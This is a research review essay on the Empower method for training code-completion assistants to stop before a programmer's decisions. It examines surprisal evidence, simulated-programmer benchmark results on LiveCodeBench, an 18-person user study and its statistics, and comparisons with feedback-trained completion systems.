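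Rong, Sefidi Esfahani and colleagues (2026), in *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?*, found a messier pattern in 50 methods from open-source Java projects. They measured perplexity, another way of expressing how hard a text is for a model to predict. Some of the largest spikes came at conditions and loops, where one would expect decisions, but others came at type names, fixed values and even separators. A spike could come from the program doing something unexpected, or just from a rare name or the model splitting a word into odd pieces.

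Rong and colleagues mainly tested whether code that is less predictable to a language model is harder for people to understand. The correlation between a method's overall perplexity and how often people misunderstood it was only 0.18, too weak to distinguish from chance with 50 methods. They also looked at 171 changes that reviewers had requested to make code clearer. The older version had the higher perplexity in 47 per cent of cases, which is close to chance. These results concern difficulty, which isn't the same as importance, and earlier research with brain recordings did find that surprisal at individual tokens matched momentary confusion. Still, the results are a reason to be cautious about treating a model's surprisal as a measure of any aspect of a programmer's thinking.

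The amount of surprise also depends on things unrelated to the programmer's choices. Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues (2025), in *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, measured the perplexity of 2,254 files from 881 GitHub projects with 18 models. Perplexity was high for shell scripts and low for Java, and strongly typed languages were generally more predictable than weakly typed ones. Perplexity also varied by model. With a fixed threshold, Empower would therefore tend to stop sooner in a shell script than in a Java program, and changing the estimator might change where it stops. Some of this variation may be reasonable, if a line of shell script leaves the programmer more choices. The rest would come from how Java is written or from the estimator's training data.

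Training can also change where a model is uncertain. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, trained models to decide whether two numbers in company reports referred to the same fact. After reinforcement learning alone, the forks tended to be general connecting words such as "but", while models first trained on worked examples had forks at words more relevant to the task. An estimator trained on a company's code might similarly be uncertain in more useful places than the general models Ellis and colleagues used.

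Words can also be easy to predict when they depend on an uncertain earlier choice. *R-U-SURE?* (2023), a method for marking the parts of a suggestion that a user is likely to edit, found that simple rules based on token probability missed words that were likely only because of an unlikely word before them. If a suggestion uses the order number to detect duplicates, every later mention of the order number is easy to predict, but all of them are wrong if the first one is. Empower's strict threshold largely avoids this problem by ending the example at the first unlikely token. At the looser threshold, an example can continue past such a token, and the words that depend on it then barely lower the example's overall probability.

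Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, ran the most relevant experiment with people. Thirty programmers each had up to ten minutes to correct each of three imperfect programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. One program had no highlighting. In another, the editor highlighted tokens that Codex had given a probability below about 0.69. Any such token would end an Empower example at the strict threshold of 0.80. In the remaining program, it highlighted tokens that programmers were likely to change, based on what at least four of six earlier participants had done. The two kinds of highlighting covered almost the same amount of text.

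| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

Programmers were significantly faster when the highlights marked tokens likely to be edited than when they marked low-probability tokens. The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant. Highlighting low-probability tokens gave no clear benefit over no highlighting, and some participants found it distracting.

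When programs were shown without highlights, so the marking couldn't affect what people did, programmers changed or removed about 21 per cent of all tokens. They changed or removed 23 per cent of the low-probability tokens, so low probability barely helped predict where people would intervene. For tokens that earlier participants had often edited, the figure was 47 per cent. In one program, the main mistake was an extra "0", which wasn't highlighted because Codex had given it a high enough probability. The low-probability highlights fell on correct words such as `if` and `return`.

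This doesn't refute Empower. Codex is now a very old model, and Vasconcelos and colleagues studied mistakes in code it had already written, whereas Empower is meant to stop before a guess. The comparison also favoured the highlights for likely edits, because they came from people who had corrected the same three programs. A general version of those highlights would need records of many programmers' edits. Companies with popular coding tools have such records, but Empower's training doesn't use them. If programmers at the company with the unusual invoices kept replacing `round`, the records would show it, however predictable the call was.

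## Tests with simulated programmers

Empower could be useful in practice even if unpredictable text is a poor guide to people's decisions. To see whether it leads to more correct programs, Ellis and colleagues first tested it with a simulated programmer, a language model that accepts or rejects suggestions and writes the rest of the code itself. Simulation makes it practical to test many assistants on hundreds of problems, which would take people a very long time.

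### How a simulated session works

The problems come from LiveCodeBench, which collects problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records when each one appeared, so that researchers can leave out any that a model may have seen in training (*LiveCodeBench*, 2024). Ellis and colleagues used release 6 for this reason. The full release has 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents. Ellis and colleagues report using 554 of them, but their results fit 454 better. One of the main pass rates is 0.176, which matches 80 problems out of 454 but no whole number of problems out of 554. The comparisons between assistants don't depend on which number is right.

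The programmer model gets the problem statement, while the assistant gets only the code so far. In each round, the programmer writes out its reasoning about the assistant's suggestion, then accepts it, rejects it or declares the program finished. If the program isn't finished, the programmer writes up to 10 tokens of its own. A session lasts at most 50 rounds.

Ellis and colleagues instruct the programmer to accept any suggestion that introduces no bugs and either helps solve the problem or improves the code. They also tell it not to reject a suggestion for being minor or short. The programmer can't change earlier code, so if it accepts thirty lines with the wrong rule for duplicate orders, it can't delete them. This makes a wrong assumption more harmful than it would be in a real editor, which favours an assistant that avoids guessing.

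They compared Empower, at its strict threshold of 0.32, with these baselines:

- the assistant model without any further training
- the same untrained model with its suggestions cut off after 10 or 20 tokens
- the models fine-tuned on continuations of 10 tokens, 20 tokens or a random length.

### Counting what the programmer reads and writes

The main measure is pass@1, the share of problems for which the submitted program passes every test. Ellis and colleagues also report the acceptance rate and a new measure, the discounted pass rate (DPR), which takes the programmer's effort into account. For one problem, it is

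$$\text{DPR} = \mathbf{1}_{\text{correct}} \cdot 0.999^{\,0.1 R + 0.5 W}.$$

$R$ is the number of suggested tokens the programmer reads, and $W$ is the number of tokens the programmer writes. The first factor is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. A token written counts five times as much as a token read, because Ellis and colleagues assume checking code is usually easier than writing it. The final score is the average over all problems.

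A programmer who reads 400 tokens of suggestions, writes 300 tokens and submits a correct program has an exponent of 40 + 150 = 190 and a score of about 0.83. If the programmer accepted half of the suggested text, the program is 500 tokens long, and writing all of it by hand would have scored 0.78. The assistant's help therefore raised the score by only about 0.05, whereas a single bug would have reduced it to zero. With these constants, the DPR depends far more on whether programs are correct than on how much effort they take. It also ignores effort spent on failed programs, and most programs failed with every assistant in the test.

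### Results with two programmer models

These are the results for the Llama-3.1-8B assistant with each of the two programmer models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, with standard errors for pass@1:

| Assistant | Pass@1 (Gemma) | Accepted | DPR | Pass@1 (Llama-70B) | Accepted | DPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empower | 0.176 ± 0.018 | 67.0% | 0.150 | 0.282 ± 0.021 | 31.7% | 0.208 |
| Fine-tuned, 20 tokens | 0.070 ± 0.012 | 23.1% | 0.057 | 0.097 ± 0.014 | 16.5% | 0.066 |
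| Fine-tuned, 10 tokens | 0.062 ± 0.011 | 26.8% | 0.053 | 0.104 ± 0.014 | 25.7% | 0.074 |
| Fine-tuned, random length | – | – | – | 0.112 ± 0.015 | 18.4% | 0.075 |
| Untrained, 10-token limit | 0.064 ± 0.011 | 64.9% | 0.057 | 0.156 ± 0.017 | 53.7% | 0.127 |
| Untrained | 0.064 ± 0.011 | 38.3% | 0.055 | 0.170 ± 0.018 | 29.7% | 0.134 |

With Gemma, Empower's pass rate was two and a half times that of the best baseline, a difference of about five standard errors. With Llama-70B, the rate rose from 0.170 to 0.282, a difference of about four standard errors.

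Empower also had the highest pass rate and DPR with both Qwen assistants. When Gemma was the simulated programmer, Empower scored 0.178 with Qwen3-8B and 0.170 with Qwen3-14B, while the best baseline scored 0.101 with each. When Llama-70B was the programmer, Qwen3-14B scored 0.249 ± 0.020 under Empower and 0.174 ± 0.018 with the 10-token limit. The only close result was for Qwen3-8B with Llama-70B, where Empower scored 0.218 ± 0.019 and the 10-token limit scored 0.198 ± 0.019.

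The fine-tuned baselines are the most informative comparison because they were trained on the same programs as Empower. Empower beat them in every comparison, so its success can't come just from learning the programmer model's style. With Llama-70B as the programmer, fine-tuning an assistant on text of fixed or random length usually made it worse than leaving it untrained, probably because those examples taught it to write text it could not predict, such as `customer` when the code so far gave no hint of the rule.

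Still, many of Empower's examples at the strict threshold are probably only a few tokens long, and no fine-tuned baseline used a fixed length below 10, so some of the gain could come from making very short suggestions. A baseline matched to the average length of Empower's examples would separate this effect from the effect of stopping at the right places.

Dividing DPR by the pass rate gives the average score of the correct programs alone. For the Llama assistant with Llama-70B, this average is 0.74 under Empower, 0.79 for the untrained model and 0.81 with the 10-token limit. Empower's average is slightly below that of the 10-token limit for all three assistants and both programmers. Its higher DPR therefore comes from more correct programs, and there is no sign that the programmer read and wrote less for each one. The lower average may be because the additional problems Empower helped to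 solve needed longer programs.

### High acceptance, fewer correct programs

For all three assistant models, Llama-70B accepted suggestions from the untrained assistant with a 10-token limit more often than suggestions from Empower. With the Llama assistants, Llama-70B accepted 54 per cent of the untrained assistant's suggestions and solved 16 per cent of the problems, whereas it accepted 32 per cent of Empower's suggestions and solved 28 per cent. Acceptance rate was therefore a poor guide to which of these two assistants led to more correct programs.

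Ellis and colleagues suggest that programmers are more likely to accept short suggestions, whether or not they lead to a correct program. A ten-token suggestion may contain no visible bug but still commit the programmer to an approach that fails later. The instruction not to reject short suggestions probably increased the effect, but acceptance rates can be misleading with real programmers too. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), which tested assistants with people, programmers spent less time coding with CodeLlama-34b than with the smaller CodeLlama-7b. But they accepted only 5 per cent of the larger model's suggestions and 9 per cent of the smaller model's, though the difference in acceptance rates was not statistically significant.

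These results are evidence against using acceptance rate to measure helpfulness. They are weaker evidence about training on accepted and rejected suggestions, because an untrained model that is cut off after 10 tokens doesn't learn which suggestions are worth making.

### The 192 per cent claim and the missing comparisons

According to the abstract of the 2025 paper, Empower raised a simulated programmer's success rate "by an average of 192% over an SFT baseline". The paper's tables don't support this. With Gemma as the programmer, the gains over the model fine-tuned on 20 tokens were 107 per cent for Qwen3-8B, 151 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 93 per cent for Qwen3-14B, an average of 117 per cent. The averages over the other fine-tuned baselines, and with Llama-70B as the programmer, range from about 88 to 109 per cent. These gains are still large, since they roughly double the success rate.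 The only comparison close to 192 per cent is the Llama assistant's gain of 191 per cent over the model fine-tuned on 20 tokens, with Llama-70B as the programmer. Ellis and colleagues dropped the 192 per cent figure from their ICML abstract, although the project page still gives it.

More seriously, neither table shows how the programmer performs alone. The assistants are much smaller than the programmer models, so their suggestions may be worse than what the programmer would have written. Since the programmer can't undo a mistake after accepting it, an assistant could lower the programmer's success rate. Empower might then come first only because it interferes least. Empower's pass rates with Gemma as the programmer are almost the same for all three assistants, between 0.170 and 0.178, which is expected if they mostly reflect Gemma's own ability. The rates with Llama-70B vary more, from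 0.218 to 0.282, which fits this explanation less well.

A test without an assistant would be easy to run. If Gemma wrote 500-token programs without help, each correct one would score 0.78, so it would have to solve about 19 per cent of the problems to match the DPR of 0.150 it achieved with the Llama assistant under Empower. That seems easily achievable for a model that solved 17.6 per cent with help. The test would have to take account of the 50-round limit, because a programmer writing 10 tokens a round can produce only 500 tokens unaided.

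The 2025 version also has no baseline trained on feedback. Ellis and colleagues explain that optimizing the DPR directly would require data from real interactions or an accurate model of people, both of which are hard to obtain. But their simulated programmer accepted or rejected thousands of suggestions, and training an assistant on those decisions would have shown whether such feedback teaches a model where to stop, at least in simulation. The ICML abstract and the summary for general readers mention neither this comparison nor one with an unassisted programmer. The 2025 tables omit the untrained assistant with a 20-token limit, which real participants later compared with Empower.

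### How well simulated users predict real ones

The paper's simulated programmers accepted between 17 and 67 per cent of suggestions from the Llama assistants, depending on the assistant, whereas the real programmers in its user study accepted about 8 per cent of Empower's. The user study used different problems and a looser threshold, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this size suggests that the simulated programmers were much more willing to accept suggestions.

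Research on customer service has found the same tendency. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers with the same requests. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers, which volunteered more information and complained less. Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to coding. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied a similar setting and found that an agent's success rate could change by 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user.

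Real programmers also differ from simulated ones in other ways. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development*, recorded 1,246 developers at work for three days and had a language model invent a matching record for each one. About 40 per cent of the real developers' recorded actions were selecting text or moving the cursor, and another 13 per cent were switching views. One developer opened several irrelevant files, undid an edit and failed a test before fixing a crash. The simulated developers mostly went straight from reading the code to editing it and running the tests. Ellis and colleagues' simulated programmer is even more restricted, since it can only add text at the end.

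These differences affected training too. Li and colleagues trained models to predict what real developers were trying to do. Training Qwen3-8B on simulated records alone reduced its accuracy from 2.5 to 2.0 per cent, while training on real records raised it to 5.8 per cent. Training on simulated records and then real ones gave the highest accuracy, 7.6 per cent. Empower was also trained on code written by a model, so the simulated test can't show how well the method predicts what people would type.

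Deciding whether to accept a suggestion resembles a task in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026), in which people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on the rest or look the answer up themselves. Wang and Hu gave the same task to older open models of up to 72 billion parameters. The best model's rates of reliance differed from people's by 22.5 percentage points on average. The largest model was off by 30.9 points, although it ranked the 15 conditions in nearly the same order as people did. On the smaller differences between subjects such as law and mathematics, all the models in this part of the study did worse than a rule that assumed no difference. Simulated users may therefore be more reliable for detecting large differences than for measuring them. Empower's lead over the baselines was mostly large, so this offers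 some support for the lead but not for its measured size.

An assistant that learns from a simulated user may also improve only with that user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained one assistant with a model told to play a user, and another with a model fine-tuned on messages from real users. In a study with 283 people, the first assistant did no better than the untrained original, winning 51 per cent of comparisons, while the second won 58 per cent. This is a reason for caution about the missing feedback-trained baseline, which could have done well by learning the habits of Gemma or Llama-70B. On a separate benchmark, however, the two trained assistants did not differ significantly in coding, perhaps because success there depends more on finding a correct answer than on responding to the user.

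Results for simulation are more encouraging in code generation. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) tested a method that asks users questions to check whether generated code does what they want. The method improved pass@1 with both real and simulated users, and the final rate with real users was between the rates with two simulators. Outside coding, *SimulatorArena* (2025) found that simulators given profiles of real users had a rank correlation of 0.7 with human judgements in mathematics tutoring and document writing.

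Simulated users can also be based on records of real programming sessions. In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026), simulated follow-up requests contained everything the real developer had asked for in 60 per cent of the cases compared, and some of it in another 30 per cent. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) tested whether such simulators can distinguish good assistance from bad. They replayed 89 recorded sessions with two coding agents, one told to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and the other told to avoid them. With their own simulator, which models what the user wanted and why, the agent told to avoid those actions had a 66 per cent win rate. With three other simulators, it did not do significantly better than the other agent.

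Even the best simulator's replies scored 53 out of 100 for similarity to the real user's, and 45 when it had to write three in a row. In about half of the replays, it asked for work that the real user had never requested. Ellis and colleagues' simulated programmer was not based on any real person's sessions, and it could go through 50 rounds on a single problem.

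## The user study and what it says about preference-trained assistants

Ellis and colleagues also tested Empower with 18 real programmers. Fourteen said they would rather use it than Base-20, which is the model Empower started from, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with no further training and a limit of 20 tokens per suggestion. This result is the best evidence that people like working with Empower. But no participant tried an assistant trained on accepted and rejected suggestions, so the study is only indirect evidence on whether to train assistants for empowerment or on feedback.

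### One problem, three attempts

Each participant got one of two Python problems at random. In Lava Trap, the program moves a player around a square grid and prints the player's position after each command, or "Game Over" if the player steps on lava. In Special Keyboard, the program works out what appears when someone types on a keyboard with three toggle keys. One is an ordinary Caps Lock, one doubles every consonant, and one blocks everything except digits and the first full stop. Participants had starter code that read the input, test cases they could run, and Python's documentation, but nothing else from the internet.

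They first spent up to 25 minutes on the problem without an assistant. Then they opened the same problem again and worked with each assistant in turn for up to 15 minutes, taking notes on what they liked and disliked. The software labeled the assistants Assistant 1 and Assistant 2, put them in random order and hid that order from the researcher, which made the study double-blind. At the end, participants ranked the two assistants. The editor also recorded what they typed and accepted.

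Ellis and colleagues chose both versions after a pilot study, in which people tended to prefer Empower with a threshold of 4 and, among the baselines, Base-20. These are the results:

| Measure | Empower | Base-20 | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked as more enjoyable to use | 14 of 18 (78%) | 4 of 18 | 0.015 |
| Ranked as more relevant | 11 of 18 (61%) | 7 of 18 | 0.240 |
| Ranked as needing fewer deletions | 17 of 18 (94%) | 1 of 18 | 0.00007 |
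| Acceptance rate | 8.08% | 6.18% | 0.0002 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 | 0.0118 |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 | – |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 | – |

In their summary for general readers, Ellis and colleagues suggest that people like an assistant that does the easy tasks and leaves them the interesting work.

### How far to trust the numbers

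A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference. If all 18 participants had chosen an assistant by coin toss, 14 or more would have picked Empower 1.5 per cent of the time, which matches the reported p-value of 0.015. The p-values for the other two rankings fit the same calculation. The test is one-sided, so it counts only results in Empower's favour. Participants could also have preferred Base-20, so a two-sided test is more appropriate, and it gives a p-value of about 0.03.

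The two-sided p-value is still just below the usual limit of 0.05. If one of the fourteen participants who preferred Empower had chosen Base-20 instead, it would have been 0.10. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of similar programmers who would prefer Empower runs from 52 to 94 per cent, so a majority probably would, but it could be a slim one. For relevance, the two-sided p-value is 0.48, which is no evidence of a difference. The ranking on deletions is the most secure result in the study, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.0001.

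The questionnaire also required participants to rank the assistants without ties, so someone who barely noticed a difference counts as much as someone who strongly disliked Base-20. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft's CodeAI and VS Code teams, 2026) describes a survey of heavy users who had been trying a new model for a week, with "no noticed difference" as a possible answer. Of the 25 who replied, 22 chose that answer. They were comparing the new model with their memory of the old one, which is harder than comparing two assistants in one sitting, but the result suggests that real changes to a completion tool can be hard to notice.

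The acceptance figures are weaker evidence than their small p-value suggests. Multiplying the averages by 18 gives about 3,700 suggestions from Empower and 6,000 from Base-20. A one-sided test that treats each suggestion as an independent trial gives a p-value of 0.0002, the value in the paper. But the suggestions are not independent. A programmer deep in thought may ignore ten in a row, and an assistant that has misread the code may repeat the same bad suggestion after every keystroke.

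Even if this dependence is weak, it can matter a great deal. Suppose the outcomes of any two suggestions in the same session have a correlation of only 0.01, after allowing for how readily that person accepts suggestions. With hundreds of suggestions per session, this would nearly double the uncertainty and raise the two-sided p-value to about 0.06. The true correlation could be higher or lower. Calculating one difference per participant and testing those 18 numbers would show how much the dependence matters.

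De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, already treat users as the statistical unit in their experiments at JetBrains, a company that makes code editors. In a test with 157 Kotlin programmers, they found that a 35 per cent fall in the rate of cancelled suggestions was not statistically significant. Ellis and colleagues had the advantage that each participant used both assistants, which removes some of the variation between people. Even so, it is hard to believe that 18 people could establish a 31 per cent rise in acceptance with near certainty.

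The rise in acceptance rate is also small in absolute terms, at 1.9 percentage points, and participants accepted fewer suggestions from Empower overall. On average, each participant accepted about 17 of 208 suggestions from Empower (8.08 per cent) and about 21 of 333 from Base-20 (6.18 per cent), and dismissed or ignored the other 190 or so from Empower and over 310 from Base-20. Whether fewer rejections are worth fewer acceptances depends on how much each rejected suggestion hinders the programmer and how much each accepted one helps.

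### Shorter and rarer suggestions

Empowerment may not explain the participants' preference. They may have preferred Empower simply because it distracted them less, regardless of where its suggestions ended. Base-20 showed each participant about 27,000 characters of suggestions, while Empower showed about 9,000. If everyone used the full 15 minutes, a new suggestion appeared every 2.7 seconds with Base-20 and every 4.3 seconds with Empower.

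Base-20's suggestions probably also broke off at awkward points. Twenty tokens of code often come to about 80 characters, and its suggestions averaged 82, so most must have stopped only because they reached the 20-token limit. A programmer might find this irritating even when the missing text involved no decision. At the same number of characters per token, Empower's suggestions averaged about 11 tokens, so a 10-token limit would have matched their length more closely.

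The pilot partly answers this objection. If its participants tried shorter limits and still liked Base-20 best, shortness alone isn't what people want. But Ellis and colleagues give no figures for the pilot, so it is hard to know how strong this evidence is.

The deletion results are what one would expect from the difference in suggestion length, because accepting a longer suggestion leaves more text to delete if part of it is wrong. Participants deleted an average of 9.56 characters for Empower, or 22 per cent of the average suggestion length of 43.6, and 12.91 characters for Base-20, or 16 per cent of the average of 82.2. These percentages are rough because accepted suggestions may have been shorter than average, especially for Base-20, but they provide no evidence that participants kept a larger share of what they accepted from Empower.

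Base-20 may have contributed more code than Empower. If accepted suggestions were of average length, each participant kept about 1,430 characters from Base-20 and 570 from Empower. The real gap is probably smaller, but Base-20 could still have scored higher on accepted and retained characters, the measure that GitHub uses.

Of the three rankings, relevance seems closest to what Empower is meant to improve, since a suggestion that stops before a wrong guess should seem more relevant than one that includes it. But relevance showed the smallest difference. The large differences were in enjoyment and deletions, which could both improve simply because there is less text on the screen. These results don't rule out the empowerment explanation, but they fit the simpler explanation of shorter suggestions at least as well.

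Changes unrelated to a model's training can greatly affect how people react to it. Microsoft's teams kept their model the same but changed the editor so that a suggestion the user had ignored no longer came back in a different visual form. Dismissed suggestions per user fell by 22.4 per cent, while the number of accepted suggestions and the amount of text retained didn't change significantly. Showing people fewer unwanted suggestions is valuable, but doing so doesn't require a theory of human influence.

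The study's threshold makes the empowerment explanation harder to defend. According to the project page, the objective trains an assistant that "completes the obvious and no more". That fairly describes the strict threshold of 0.32, at which an 11-token training example needs an average probability of about 0.98 per token. The study used a threshold of 4, at which an average of 0.78 is enough and the whole continuation can have a probability as low as 1 in 16. Text that meets this looser threshold is plausible, but few people would call it obvious.

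This also limits how well the two sets of experiments support each other. Ellis and colleagues report simulated results only for the strict version, and their main study with people used only the loose one. People in the pilot tended to prefer the loose version, which suggests that programmers want an assistant to write somewhat more than the theory recommends.

Empower also differed from Base-20 in having been fine-tuned on thousands of Python programs. Such fine-tuning could make a chat model better at completing code regardless of where the examples end. This is probably not the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on fixed-length examples helped little or not at all in the simulated tests. However, no participant in the user study used a model fine-tuned that way.

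### Programmers who already knew what to write

Participants worked on the problem for up to 25 minutes before using their first assistant, and they used the other assistant on their third attempt, so many must have known roughly what they wanted to write. De Moor and colleagues describe earlier research that distinguishes acceleration, where a programmer knows what to do and wants to do it faster, from exploration, where the programmer wants ideas. The study mostly tested acceleration. Short, predictable completions suit that well, but someone stuck at the start might have welcomed a longer suggestion that included a few guesses.

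The problems also leave little for the programmer to decide. In Special Keyboard, an assistant that sees only the code can't know that one key doubles consonants, so stopping before that rule is sensible. But the rule comes from the problem statement, and every correct program has to follow it. As with the missing rule for duplicate orders, the assistant lacks information the programmer has. Such a problem doesn't test whether people want to make open-ended choices themselves, such as how to organize a program or which cases it should handle.

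The most surprising omission is how many people solved the problem with each assistant and how long they took, since Ellis and colleagues gave participants test cases and timers. Without the times, the number of suggestions is hard to interpret. Participants could stop as soon as they finished, so if they finished sooner with Empower, that alone would have reduced the number of suggestions they saw. Finishing sooner would count in Empower's favour, but the published results can't confirm that it happened. The ICML abstract no longer mentions that Empower made 38 per cent fewer suggestions.

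People's impressions can't replace these figures. De Moor and colleagues cite a study from early 2025 in which experienced developers believed AI tools made them about 20 per cent faster but were about 20 per cent slower with them. The tools have changed a lot since then, so the slowdown may no longer hold, but the gap between impression and measurement is a good reason to report both.

### Both assistants had general preference training

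Base-20 is a preference-trained assistant in a broad sense, because Meta tuned its underlying model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, partly on people's preferences between whole responses. Empower started from the same tuned model, so it had the same preference training. The study therefore compares two ways of adapting one preference-trained model to code completion: fine-tuning it on Empower's examples and cutting off its suggestions after 20 tokens.

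The result suggests that general preference training doesn't teach a model to complete code the way programmers like, at least for this small model. That isn't very surprising, since comparisons between two full answers to a request give a model little information about when to interrupt someone who is typing. Neither assistant was trained on programmers' reactions to inline suggestions, so the result isn't evidence that such training would fail.

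Cursor's simplified reward gives some idea of what such training would do. It favours silence when the chance of acceptance is below 25 per cent. The average suggestion would score −0.19 from Base-20 and −0.17 from Empower, so a model trained on this reward would learn to withhold most of what either assistant showed the participants.

The study doesn't show whether participants preferred Empower because it interrupted them less or because it stopped before their decisions, and these explanations have opposite implications for which method is better. If they wanted fewer interruptions, they might have liked a feedback-trained assistant even more. If they liked where Empower stopped, feedback would help only if the model learned from rejections to stop in similar places.

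### Results for assistants that learned from users

The published gains from training on feedback look similar to Empower's. In late 2025, updates to Cursor's Tab model and GitHub's edit model each cut suggestions by a fifth to a quarter and raised the acceptance rate by just over a quarter. Cursor's update used feedback from users, while GitHub's used a grader instead. Empower made 38 per cent fewer suggestions than Base-20 and had a 31 per cent higher acceptance rate.

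JetBrains got even larger gains in acceptance without changing its completion model at all. De Moor and colleagues trained a small classifier on records of which suggestions users had accepted, ignored or rejected. It uses information such as typing speed, along with features of the suggestion, to decide whether to show it. These are the changes from the same product without the filter:

| Language | Users | Acceptance rate | Cancellation rate | Share of code from completions |
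|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 278 | +46.5% | −36.7% | −9.6% (not significant) |
| Python | 205 | +32.9% | −15.5% (not significant) | −14.0% (not significant) |
| Kotlin | 157 | +47.6% | −35.0% (not significant) | −13.9% (not significant) |

The filter also applied a few fixed rules, such as hiding code that wouldn't compile, and these rules probably account for some of the gains. The last column suggests the same trade-off as in the Empower study. Users accepted a larger share of the suggestions they saw, but less of their code may have come from completions. Feedback on accepted suggestions can thus make an assistant more restrained and get its suggestions accepted more often, without any estimate of how predictable the programmer is.

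These systems can't be fairly ranked by their percentages, since each is a gain over a different starting point. Cursor and GitHub compared new models with considerably tuned ones already in their products. GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates in the summer of 2025 before it found one good enough to replace its May model. Base-20 had no tuning for code completion apart from its prompt and its limit. A 31 per cent gain over Base-20 could be easier to achieve than a 5 per cent gain over a mature product.

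Acceptance rates also depend on what a company counts. At JetBrains, only 31 per cent of requests to the model led to a completion that users saw. The rest often went unseen because the user had typed something else in the meantime. Users accepted 31 per cent of the completions they saw, which gives an acceptance rate of about 10 per cent per request. Empower's 8 per cent may be low because of the hard problems, the small model or the method of counting, and the published figures don't separate these.

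The same model can look better or worse than its rival depending on the software around it, so someone who compared only the training methods could reach either conclusion. Microsoft's teams trained a model by reinforcement learning with a language-model grader. They had revised the grader's instructions over 24 rounds so that its grades better matched records of what users accepted and dismissed. They then tested the model against the two models it would replace. Without changes to the editor, the new model increased dismissed suggestions by 12 per cent and reduced retained text by 12 to 13 per cent. After four changes to how the editor handled its output, dismissals were 10 per cent lower than with the old models, and the loss of retained text was no longer statistically significant. The fall in dismissals is not significant either after correcting for the experiment's twelve measures.

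CollabLLM is a slightly closer comparison because it starts from the same model as Empower, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But Wu and colleagues' participants rated a chat assistant for writing prose, and their ratings can't sensibly be converted into the share of programmers who would choose one completion tool over another.

### An experiment that could settle the question

No published study as of early December 2026 seems to have compared an empowerment-trained coding assistant directly with one trained on accepted and rejected suggestions. The closest is *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), which compares Claude Code with Aporia, an assistant designed to help developers discover and express their design decisions. Participants used each tool for 25 minutes. The tools had neutral names, and their order was balanced across participants. Because the tools have different designs,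 the study can't show which training signal is better, but its tasks are a useful model for such a comparison. In one, any logged-in user of a conference website can read every paper, and the participant has to decide who should see what and restrict access accordingly.

A direct test would train three assistants from the same base model, including one trained on Empower's examples and another on programmers' reactions to its own suggestions. Those reactions would need to be collected over several rounds, because the assistant's suggestions would change as it learned. The programmers who gave this feedback should not take part in the final test. The study by Ellis and colleagues already recorded about 9,700 reactions, but they came from only 18 people working on two problems, and a fair test would need far more variety.

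The remaining assistant would control for length. It would train on the same programs and example lengths as Empower, but with the lengths shuffled among the examples, so one that should stop after 3 tokens might stop after 15. If Empower did no better than this control, the places where it stops would not matter. The researchers could then adjust the assistants until all three showed suggestions of similar length about equally often. They should also run a version without this adjustment, because part of what each method is supposed to teach is when to make no suggestion.

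Programmers would use the assistants for several weeks on their own projects, switching between them in random order. The study would need far more than 18 participants. If 60 per cent of programmers preferred one assistant, a study with 18 people would have only a 9 per cent chance of detecting that preference with a two-sided test. Raising the chance to 80 per cent would take about 200 people.

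The researchers should focus on how long people take to produce correct programs and how much of the code they later have to fix, rather than on which assistant they prefer. They could also assign tasks that leave a decision open, such as how to handle duplicate orders, and ask participants to write down their intended rule before they start. Comparing these rules with the finished programs would show how often an assistant had replaced the programmer's choice with its own guess, including when the programmer accepted the guess without noticing.

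The two methods should differ most in those unnoticed cases. If the argument for empowerment is right, the feedback-trained assistant will have more of them, because its training rewards a wrong guess whenever the programmer accepts it. If the argument for feedback is right, they will be too rare to matter much, and the assistant will make up for them by completing names and other choices that programmers are happy to hand over. The researchers could also add an assistant trained on both signals, along the lines Sharma and colleagues suggest.

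## From code completion to agents that carry out whole tasks

A completion assistant returns control to the programmer every few seconds, because its suggestion does nothing until the programmer accepts it. An agent can take many steps without waiting for approval. Suppose the programmer with the list of orders asks an agent to remove the duplicates from the company's database. The agent has to find the right table, decide what counts as a duplicate, write, test and run a script, and perhaps change the checkout page to prevent new duplicates. Most of these steps are routine, but deciding what counts as a duplicate is not, and the programmer may be away when the agent has to do it.

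Ellis and colleagues discuss agents of this kind only briefly. They suggest that an assistant could infer when the user would predictably take an action, and then take it automatically. They think developers could train such agents at scale just by configuring the likelihood estimator for the new domain. They didn't try this, and developers would need to configure more than the estimator.

### The user's actions, the state and the horizon

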